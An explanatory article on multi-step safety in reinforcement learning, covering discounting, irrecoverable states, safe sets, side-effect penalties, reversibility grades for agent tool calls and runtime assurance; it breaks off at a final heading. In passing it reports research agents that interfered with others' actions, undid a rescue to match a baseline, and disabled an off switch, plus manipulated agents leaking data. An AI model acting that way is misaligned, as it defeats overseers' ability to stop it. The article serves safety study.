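# Multi-step safety in reinforcement learning: giving up reward now to avoid catastrophe later

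## How a reinforcement learning agent weighs present against future reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes an action, receives a number called a reward that scores the immediate result, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists games, robotics, self-driving vehicles, power systems, health care and the later stages of training large language models among the uses of reinforcement learning.

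Safety is harder when harm arrives late. An action can earn the most reward at the next step and still lead to a catastrophe ten or a thousand steps later. To avoid the catastrophe, the agent has to accept less reward now. The basic mathematics of reinforcement learning already includes a rule for trading reward now against reward later, and that rule shapes what an agent does even before anyone adds a safety measure.

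### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The agent then receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This move is called a transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. For example, if wear on a bearing affects when a machine will fail, the state must include that wear.

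A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may pick a single action or assign a probability to each one, in which case π(a | s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. Training changes the policy but not the reward or the transitions, which are part of the problem the agent is given.

Some tasks, like a game of chess, end and start again, and researchers call each run an episode. Other tasks continue indefinitely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 from then on.

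An invented example, a pump with two speeds, illustrates these terms. Running the pump slowly gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Once the pump runs fast for one step, it must keep running fast, which gives a reward of 2 per step for k steps, including the first. It then breaks permanently and gives no reward. Here k is 10, so the pump has eleven states: intact, nine states that count down the remaining fast steps, and broken. Without the countdown, the model would not be Markov, because the time of breakdown would depend on how long ago the fast run began. The controller can choose a speed only while the pump is intact. The nine countdown states are irrecoverable because every course of action from them ends in a breakdown, even though the pump still works and gives the higher reward. The broken state is absorbing in Murphy's sense.

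Now suppose the controller maximises only the reward of the next step. Running the pump fast earns 2 and running it slowly earns 1, so the controller runs it fast. Such an agent is called myopic. Running the pump fast earns 20 in total, whereas running it slowly earns 20 after 20 steps and more with every step after that.

### Discounting

To do better, the agent needs a measure that covers more than one step. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counted for less:

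G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each reward rₜ is multiplied by γ to the power t. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent is myopic. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as near ones.

One reason to discount future reward is that undiscounted totals can be infinite, which makes them impossible to compare. A pump that yields a reward of 1 at every step forever and one that yields 2 both have infinite totals, so the totals can't show which is better. With a discount factor γ below 1, the sum is finite, and for a constant reward R it equals R/(1−γ). The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of γ = 0.9 and R = 1, where the return is 10.

 

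Murphy also interprets discounting as treating the interaction as if it had a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.99, there is a 1 per cent chance per step that no further reward will count, so the pump's controller has about a 90 per cent chance of still being able to earn reward after the ten fast steps.

Engineers also treat γ as a setting to tune. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents built on neural networks generally perform much more stably with γ below 1, even when the task's real objective involves no discounting. The γ in a finished system may therefore have been chosen because it made training run smoothly, without anyone considering how much the distant future matters.

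The usual estimate of how far ahead an agent looks is about 1/(1−γ) steps, called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues relate this horizon to a half-life, since it is proportional to the number of steps after which a reward has lost half its value. The length of a step in seconds depends on the system. In Murphy's example, a controller acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95, so its horizon of 20 steps lasts two seconds.

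The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and reward beyond it still counts. For γ = 0.99, the rule puts the horizon at step 100, but about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond that. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps H such that everything from step H onward carries at most a chosen small share η of the total weight. The share beyond the first H steps is γ to the power H, so for γ = 0.99, half the weight falls within the first 69 steps and 95 per cent within the first 299.

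### Values and the Bellman equation

Because transitions and policies can involve chance, the agent uses expected returns to choose its actions. The value function V gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. The action-value function Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Q is more directly useful for choosing, because the agent can compare the Q-values of the available actions and choose the action with the highest one.

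Adding up an endless series for every state would be hopeless, but values have a structure that avoids it. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vπ(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the state that comes after it. The two sums average over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. A second version describes the best possible policy, written with a star:

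Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)

The Bellman optimality equation replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum, because the best policy takes the best action at every later step. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and at least one deterministic policy achieves the optimal value from every state.

For the pump one can solve it by hand, starting at the end. The broken state is worth 0. The state with one fast step left is worth 2. With two left the value is 2 + 0.99 × 2 = 3.98, with three left it is 5.94, and so on back to the first fast step, whose Q-value is 19.1. The closed form gives the same figure:

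Fast: 2 · (1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ) = 200 × 0.0956 ≈ 19.1

Slow: 1 / (1 − γ) = 100

So with γ = 0.99 the agent runs the pump slowly, even without a safety rule. Running slowly for a while and then switching to fast does no better, because at every later step with the pump intact, the agent still compares a return of 100 for running slowly with 19.1 for running fast. After discounting, running fast earns an extra 9.6 over the first ten steps but forfeits 90.4 from later steps.

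A computer can reach the same answer without working backwards, by a method called value iteration. It starts with a guess, say 0 for every value, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the second equation. Each round extends the calculation one more step into the future. After the first round the values are 2 for fast and 1 for slow, which is the myopic comparison. For the pump, fast stays ahead through ten rounds. In the eleventh, the calculation reaches past the breakdown for the first time, and slow takes the lead at 19.9 against 19.1 and keeps it from then on. The values take much longer to settle than the choice does. Chen and colleagues show that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge slowly when γ is near 1, and after 100 rounds the estimate for slow is still only about 67.

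Value iteration needs the transitions and rewards in advance. A reinforcement learning agent usually lacks them and has to estimate Q from experience, so the quality of its choices depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### How much the choice depends on γ

Nothing about the pump changes in the following comparison except the discount factor.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of slow | Value of fast | Choice |
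|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | fast |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | fast |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 13.0 | fast |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 16.1 | slow |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 19.1 | slow |

The agent prefers fast running when γ is below about 0.933, which corresponds to an effective horizon of roughly 15 steps. Fast running doubles the reward for ten steps and gives up all reward afterwards, so it has the higher return whenever the first ten steps carry more than half of the total weight. At γ = 0.9 they carry 65 per cent, so the agent breaks the pump even though its effective horizon is as long as the delay before the breakdown and its values fully account for the breakdown. An engineer who lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.9 to stabilise training would reverse the controller's decision, quite possibly without noticing.

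An alternative is to drop γ and fix an end point. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes this finite-horizon version, in which the agent maximises the plain sum of rewards over a known number of steps, and credits it with avoiding "discounting bias", the systematic tendency to favour short-term reward. This does remove the bias, but the agent may still cause damage as the task ends. If the pump's controller has 100 steps, its best plan is to run slowly for 90 and fast for the last 10, which earns 110 instead of the 100 from running slowly throughout, but breaks the pump at the final step. That does no harm if the task is really over, but if someone needs the pump the next day, the end point was set too early.

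For tasks that never end, Murphy describes another substitute, the average reward per step. A permanently broken pump averages 0 in the long run, so this measure always favours running the pump slowly.

Language models are a current example of training with a fixed end point. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard reinforcement learning terms apply to them. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. An episode is one complete response, and the reward is typically a single score at the end. Nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. With a lower value, the final score would shrink with every extra token. At γ = 0.99, for example, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would receive less than a twenty-thousandth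 of the score. Setting γ to 1 makes the training as far-sighted as it can be within a response, but consequences that arrive after the last token affect the return only if the score includes an estimate of them.

Ordinary return maximisation gives some protection against delayed disaster. An agent with a high enough γ and accurate values will pass up a larger immediate reward to avoid losing more reward later. But it considers only the lost reward. A broken pump yields a reward of 0, so the agent avoids breaking it only because an intact pump would have kept producing reward. The return doesn't account for a flooded cellar or an injured operator. The protection therefore depends on how long the disaster takes to arrive and whether the reward reflects the harm it causes.

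## States from which catastrophe can no longer be avoided

If the reward does not reflect a harm, the designers have to tell the agent separately what to avoid. A list of disasters is only part of what it needs, because an action can avoid every disaster on the list at the next step and still make a later one inevitable.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in the road 30 metres ahead. The driver can change speed but can't steer away. Full braking takes 5 m/s off the speed every second, so the car needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. Even if the driver brakes at once, the car hits the pedestrian 2 seconds later at 10 m/s. But a safety check covering only the next tenth of a second would detect no collision, because the car would still be 28 metres away. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma,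 2022) uses the same situation, without the numbers, to introduce what it calls an irrecoverable state.

### Catastrophes and failure sets

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event too bad to accept "even a single time", such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In Christiano's model, an agent acts over a series of episodes, each recorded in a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A judge, called an oracle, can label any transcript as catastrophic, but only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and people could fairly expect it to handle what it observed. Because a single catastrophic transcript in the real world means that the learning method has failed, Christiano scores a method by two separate numbers, the probability of catastrophe and the reward earned if no catastrophe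 happens.

A terrible outcome is not always a catastrophe in this sense. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, 5 metres in front of a car doing 30 km/h. The car needs about 7 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian, but the driver made no catastrophically bad decision. Judging decisions also keeps the problem solvable. Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A reader replied that this assumption fails if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, because some environments will produce the bad outcome whatever the agent does. For the assumption to hold, either the environment must have limits, or the judge must consider whether the agent could have known that its actions would cause harm.

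Most technical work uses the simpler concept of a failure set, which contains the states that the designers have declared unacceptable, such as every state in which the moving car touches the pedestrian. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) lets designers include any states they like, catastrophic or not. In the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, the failures were simulated robots falling over or hitting their heads on the ground. States belong in the failure set regardless of who is to blame, so the collision beside the van is included.

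### Irrecoverable states and the safe set

An irrecoverable state lies outside the failure set, but every course of action from it ends inside. Thomas and colleagues first define it for systems without chance, where T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. A state s outside the failure set is irrecoverable if, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, the states

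s₀ = s, s₁ = T(s₀, a₀), s₂ = T(s₁, a₁), …

include a failure at some point. The engineer has to supply only the failure set. Thomas and colleagues do not ask for a list of irrecoverable states, because writing one would require knowing how the system behaves.

The definition covers every sequence of actions, so it does not depend on the agent's current policy. A poor driver may crash from 60 metres away, but the state is still recoverable because a better driver would stop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call irrecoverable states dead ends. They describe a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads, concludes that such roads are very dangerous and stops practising on them. An agent that judges states by its own current policy makes the same mistake and avoids states from which a competent policy could recover. Zhang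 and colleagues instead judge each state by the safest policy they can train.

The safe set, which mathematicians call the viability kernel, contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. The name comes from viability theory, which dates from 1976 and studies systems that have to stay within limits. *A Learnable Safety Measure* defines the kernel as the largest set of non-failure states in which every state has at least one action that keeps the agent in the set, so an agent inside it can always stay inside. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) concludes that the agent must stay in the safe set, because an agent required only to avoid the failure set at each step may reach a state where it can no longer do so.

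The car's braking distance determines the boundary of its safe set. At a speed of v m/s, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. Whether a given distance is safe therefore depends on the speed, so the state must include both.

| | Pump | Car with a top speed of 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Failure set | Broken | In contact with the pedestrian while moving |
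| Irrecoverable states | The nine countdown states | No contact yet, but less than v²/10 metres away |
| Safe set | Intact | At least v²/10 metres away |
| Longest delay before failure | 9 steps | Just under 4 seconds |

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge a similar, earlier definition in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, who wanted an agent to learn to control an industrial plant without damaging it. Hans and colleagues call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. If transitions are deterministic, a supercritical state is the same as an irrecoverable one. They call a state critical if it is on the edge of the safe set, where the agent can still avoid damage but has at least one action that causes it or makes it inevitable.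 The intact pump is critical because the controller can always switch it to fast.

They tested their method on a simulated gas turbine and point out that many of its states look safe by their current reward but are already supercritical. This is easy to check from their formulas. The state consists of the fuel level f and a vibration called humming, h. At each step the controller can raise or lower f by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming is then multiplied by 2f, using the new fuel level, so it grows whenever f is above 0.5. It can't fall below f/5. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and a reward below −1 counts as fatal.

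The reward for arriving in the state f = 0.95, h = 3 is about 3.3, nearly three times the 1.17 per step that the best policy averages. But even if the controller then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming rises to 5.4, 9.2 and 14.7. The rewards are 2.2, −0.4 and −5.9, so the third step is fatal. Any other choice of fuel produces more humming. An agent that considered only current reward would rank this state among the best it had found.

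### The warning horizon

How far ahead an agent has to look depends on how long an unavoidable failure can take to happen. Thomas and colleagues assume that every irrecoverable state leads to failure within some number of steps H*, the warning horizon, whatever the agent does. For a car with a top speed of 20 m/s, the slowest unavoidable collision happens when the car brakes fully from top speed with an obstacle just under 40 metres ahead, and it takes almost 4 seconds. If the controller acts every tenth of a second, H* is 40 steps.

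H* is measured from a state the agent has already entered, so an agent that wants to avoid that state has to look one step further. The pump breaks nine steps after it enters the first countdown state, so a controller deciding whether to run it fast has to look ten steps ahead. If the agent can predict perfectly that far ahead, it only needs to know the failure set to avoid irrecoverable states too. Thomas and colleagues also use H* to calculate how large the penalty for failure must be.

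If the number of states is finite and transitions are deterministic, H* always exists. An agent that could return to the same irrecoverable state could repeat that loop forever without failing, which contradicts the definition. The agent therefore visits each irrecoverable state at most once, so H* can't exceed the number of such states. In the pump, H* equals that number.

With infinitely many states, there may be no limit to how long an unavoidable catastrophe takes to arrive. Suppose a crack in a pipe grows by 1 per cent per step whatever the operator does, and the pipe bursts when the crack reaches 10 mm. A crack of 0.1 mm takes 463 steps to get there and one of 0.001 mm takes 926. The time grows without limit as the initial crack gets smaller, so no finite H* covers every crack. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead will therefore accept actions that start a small enough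 crack.

Even when H* exists, its value may be unknown. Thomas and colleagues advise looking further ahead than H*. In their experiments they tried 5 and 10 steps, and 10 worked slightly better. Ten steps may be enough for a robot that is about to fall over, but their method gives no assurance that they are enough for harms that take thousands of steps to develop.

### When outcomes involve chance

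Suppose now that there is a 1 per cent chance the road is wet, and the driver can't tell whether it is. On a wet road the car brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. From 45 metres away, a driver who brakes at once has a 99 per cent chance of stopping in time. It is no longer obvious whether this state is irrecoverable.

The state is supercritical under Hans and colleagues' definition, because no policy can guarantee safety. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses the same criterion: a state is in the safe set only if some policy avoids failure with probability 1. But brakes occasionally fail completely. If the model includes that possibility, every state in which the car is approaching someone is outside the safe set, and the definition no longer distinguishes careful driving from reckless driving.

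Thomas and colleagues suggest a graded version of irrecoverability. For each state s, ν*(s) is the lowest probability of ever reaching a failure that any policy can achieve. The state is p-irrecoverable if ν*(s) is at least p, and p-safe otherwise. For the car at 20 m/s, ν* is 1 below 40 metres, 0.01 between 40 and 50 metres, and 0 from 50 metres on. The state at 45 metres is therefore irrecoverable for p = 0.01 and safe for p = 0.05. If the grip of the road varied continuously, ν* would fall smoothly with distance, and each choice of p would put the boundary at a different distance, so the boundary would depend on how much risk someone decides to accept as well as on the physics that determines ν*.

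A small p gives less protection than it seems to, because ν* is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from now on. For example, if an action causes a crash with probability 0.005 and otherwise leaves the agent in a perfectly safe state, then with p = 0.01 it counts as safe every time. An agent that takes this action 100 times has a 39 per cent chance of crashing, and one that takes it 1,000 times is almost certain to crash.

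Random failures also make it harder to set a warning horizon. A machine with a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step, whatever the agent does, will eventually fail, but it is not certain to fail within any fixed number of steps. Thomas and colleagues therefore suggest a possible extension, which they did not test, in which a p-irrecoverable action need only lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. For this machine, H = 100 gives q = 0.63.

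*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for just T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is easier to check than permanent safety, but T has to be long enough to cover the delay before failure. With T = 5, four of the pump's countdown states would wrongly count as viable, because the breakdown is still six to nine steps away.

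### Irreversible changes

A change is irreversible if the agent can't get back to the earlier state. This differs from irrecoverability, which means the agent can no longer avoid the failure set. *A Learnable Safety Measure* illustrates the difference with a toy spaceship that has five states. State 5 is a crash. In state 4 the ship has not crashed but can't avoid crashing. In state 3 it can stay safe forever, although it can never return to states 1 and 2. Entering state 3 is therefore irreversible but harmless, and the safe set is {1, 2, 3}.

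The opposite case is an action that the agent can undo but that does great harm in the meantime. For example, an agent might cut the power to a hospital ward and restore it an hour later, but patients on ventilators may have died by then. Whether this action counts as reversible depends on whether the designers included the patients in the description of the state or only the power switch. Some harms, such as an hour of severe pain, may leave little lasting trace even in a full description, so a test of reversibility would largely miss them.

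Irreversibility is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to list the failures in advance. A designer who asks a robot to carry a box across a room may not think to mention the vase in its path, but breaking the vase is still irreversible. Reinforcement learning researchers have therefore tried to use lost options as a stand-in for harm.

### Relative reachability

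Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline state that the designers use for comparison. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to an outright ban because some tasks require irreversible acts. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state would forbid making one, however large the reward.

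The measure d is based on reachability. R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γᵣ to the power N that any policy can achieve, where γᵣ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y. Discounting makes distant states count as less reachable. If γᵣ = 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y from x.

An obvious choice for d is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. The trouble is that any irreversible act makes R zero and brings the full penalty of 1. Once the agent has broken one vase, breaking ninety-nine more costs nothing. Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent has put out of reach:

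d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Each state contributes the amount by which it is harder to reach than it would be from the baseline, or zero if it is easier to reach.

For the pump, let the baseline be an intact pump that keeps running slowly, and set γᵣ = 1. All eleven states are reachable from it. After one step of fast running, the controller has lost only the intact state, so d = 1/11. It loses another state at each step until the breakdown, where d reaches 10/11 and stays there. With γ = 0.9 and no penalty, the controller preferred fast running because its return was 13.0, against 10 for slow running. The discounted penalties for fast running add up to 5.9β, so any β above about 0.51 reverses that choice. This works without anyone labelling the breakdown a failure, but the penalty would be the same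 if the fast run ended in a permanent state that everyone liked, because the formula counts lost states whether or not anyone wants them.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent has to reach a goal, and can do so equally fast with or without touching the dish. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty stays low only if the sushi stays uneaten. With this baseline, the agent with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The penalty had given the agent a reason to prevent other people's irreversible actions, including ordinary ones such as eating.

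Krakovna and colleagues then set the baseline to the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline causes a different problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off and broken, so a rescued vase is a deviation from the baseline. Agents with some versions of the penalty, including relative reachability with γᵣ = 0.99, collected the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt.

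The final baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its most recent action. The agent is penalized only once for each action, when it takes it, and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But comparing the two states immediately after the action misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both cases forward, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and compare the two futures, giving later steps less weight. For the pump with γ = 0.9, the controller then receives a single penalty of 0.59β when it switches to fast, and β has to exceed about 5.1 to prevent the switch.

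In another grid world, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer path leaves the box where the agent can still move it. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents penalized for the difficulty of getting back to the baseline always took the short path. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one, because a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach.

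These results show that the penalty can work when the agent can map its world completely. Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability between all pairs of states and used a perfect simulator to predict the effects of doing nothing, and they say that this exact method is not feasible beyond grid worlds. Doing nothing can be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling it. The penalty also does not guarantee that people can stop the agent. In a test with an off switch, agents with the relative reachability penalty and the inaction baseline disabled the switch unless the penalty counted gains in reachability as well as losses.

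### Reversibility grades for software agents

Reversibility has become more immediately useful with language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as file editors, databases and email programs. Nobody can list every way a tool call might do harm, but each call is a natural point to check whether someone could undo it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8 per cent of a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The company's model Claude classified each call from its context, which often left unclear whether the action was real or part of a test and did not show how separate calls combined into longer sequences.

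Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, as they use the term, leave the world unchanged, like reading a file. Reversible actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable result, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, can be neither undone nor compensated for. The paper defines a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools in the first two classes. The ratio is easy to calculate before the task starts, but it doesn't reflect how the agent uses the tools. An agent with nineteen harmless tools and one that permanently deletes data has a ratio of 0.95, even if it calls the deletion tool first.

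Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Recovery | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect, so none needed | Act freely |
| R1 | Exact restoration | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensation at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
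| R4 | Impossible | Never act without authorisation |

An action counts as R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last condition explains why the schemes disagree about an action as common as sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi put sending an email in R4, because deleting the message does not make the reader forget it.

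Grading real tools involves many such judgements. Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools with the help of AI and placed 62 per cent in R0 and 21 per cent in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the original grades, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Sufi was a co-author and could see the AI's suggestions, so an independent reviewer might have agreed with the original grades less often.

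An undo command can also do damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the agent then restored its saved copy, which erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score between 0 and 1. Before a tool call that would change something, their program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, using a handwritten list of which tools reverse which. An exact inverse scores up to 1, compensation scores less and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks any call that scores below 0.8. In tests with six language models on simulated customer service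 in three industries, the program raised the average task reward in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and industry. Most of the larger gains came from weaker models handling airline bookings, while stronger models often did worse. Task reward measures whether the agent did its job, so these figures do not show how much harm the program prevented.

A fixed grade for each tool also overlooks what the agent has already done. Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists, and deleting the backup is reversible while the file exists, but doing both destroys the data. POLAR partly accounts for this by checking the database's current state before each call. Waghmare and Sufi do so with a rule that assigns R4 to any call that could send data outside once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs in which an attacker had successfully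 manipulated an agent. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of these runs, and the rule would have paused it in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that paused every action that writes data. The rule caught the other 11 only because it treated web page requests as a way for data to leak out.

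## Why one-step judgements of safety come too late

The schemes for grading software tools check each action just before the agent takes it. The simplest safety check does the same, blocking an action if the next state would be a failure. It also takes little computation. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), a program uses only a few arithmetic operations to replace each unsafe action with the nearest one that should keep the next state within limits.

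The argument that such a check comes too late has three premises:

1. Many failures follow an irrecoverable state.
2. The last action that could have prevented the failure often looks harmless, or even best, by its immediate reward.
3. A check that reacts only to an imminent failure therefore acts after the last chance to prevent it.

If the premises hold, designers have to judge an action by which outcomes remain possible after it. The premises hold for the pump, because switching to fast doubles the immediate reward and makes the breakdown inevitable. A one-step check raises the alarm at the tenth fast step, nine steps after the controller made its only choice. But the pump example was invented to make this point, and other tasks differ.

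### Failures that become inevitable early

Irrecoverable states are common in machines that have momentum or respond slowly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) gives the example of a walking robot that scuffs a foot. The robot doesn't fall at once, but several steps later it may be in a state from which it can't regain its balance.

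The decisive mistake can be so early that engineers need a systematic search to find it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for trained controllers that have failed a safety proof. A program calculates, step by step, every state the controller might reach. When it finds an action that leads to failure, it tries other actions at that step. If none works, it goes back one step at a time until it reaches the start or finds an action that leaves a safe way to continue. For the pump, it would have to go back nine steps. Kresse and colleagues used this method to repair unsafe controllers in three simulated control tasks.

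Guardrails, programs that check a language model's output, can have the same weakness. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), many judge risk separately at each step, so they may detect an unsafe outcome only after the model has committed to it.

### Last chances that look harmless

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) includes a shopping task in which an action can look harmless but make failure unavoidable. An agent has to bring a shopping cart under a budget of $50 before checkout, and it can remove at most five items. Suppose the cart holds eight items that cost $40, $38, $35, $30, $28, $20, $16 and $12. The agent can meet the budget only by removing the five most expensive, which leaves $48. If it removes the $12 item first, the total falls from $219 to $207, which looks like progress. But the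 lowest total it can now reach is $64, so it has already failed with four removals left.

In this case the fatal action looks harmless, but not best. An agent that removed as many dollars as possible at each step would always choose the most expensive item and succeed without foresight. Whether maximizing immediate reward leads to the wrong action therefore depends on the task and on what the reward measures.

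The immediate reward favours the wrong action when the dangerous one saves time or effort. A driver doing 20 m/s who is 41 metres from a pedestrian gets home sooner by holding that speed for another tenth of a second, but by then the car is 39 metres away and can no longer stop in time. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) describes a car that merges a little assertively and hits nobody, but sets off a wave of braking behind it. A designer could add a penalty for driving fast near pedestrians, so that the reward reflects the danger at the last safe moment, but to set that penalty correctly the designer has to work out where the danger begins.

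### Alarms after the last chance

Engineers know this problem from runtime assurance, in which a switching program lets an untrusted controller run and hands over to a trusted backup when necessary. A common rule is to simulate the untrusted controller for a fixed time and switch if the simulation reaches a failure. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this rule does not guarantee safety, because inertia and delays may leave the backup unable to prevent the failure by the time it takes over.

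The car from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose that the simulation assumes the car will hold its speed, and that the backup applies full braking of 5 m/s² as soon as the simulation predicts a collision.

| Speed | Look-ahead | Distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.1 s | 2 m | Collision at 19.5 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 20 m | Collision at 14.1 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 2 s | 40 m | Stops just in time |
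| 30 m/s | 2 s | 60 m | Collision at 17.3 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 3 s | 90 m | Stops just in time |

A look-ahead of a tenth of a second achieves almost nothing. At a speed of v m/s the car needs a look-ahead of v/10 seconds, so no fixed time is enough unless the car has a top speed. (At 20 m/s this is 2 seconds, although the warning horizon is almost 4, because a simulated car that doesn't brake reaches the pedestrian sooner.)

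As a remedy, Miller and colleagues describe switching to the backup before the system leaves the states from which the backup can keep it safe. They add that this may rule out some safe uses of the untrusted controller.

Once engineers know the safe set, they no longer need a long simulation. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) notes that a policy is safe if and only if every action it takes from a state in the safe set leads to another state in the set. A controller that uses the braking formula therefore only has to check that the car will still be at least v²/10 metres away after the next step. One step is enough because the formula already accounts for what happens when the car brakes. For most systems, nobody has such a formula. Kresse and colleagues note that calculating the set exactly can take impossibly long, and that for some broad classes of system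 no algorithm can do it in every case.

### When a one-step check is enough

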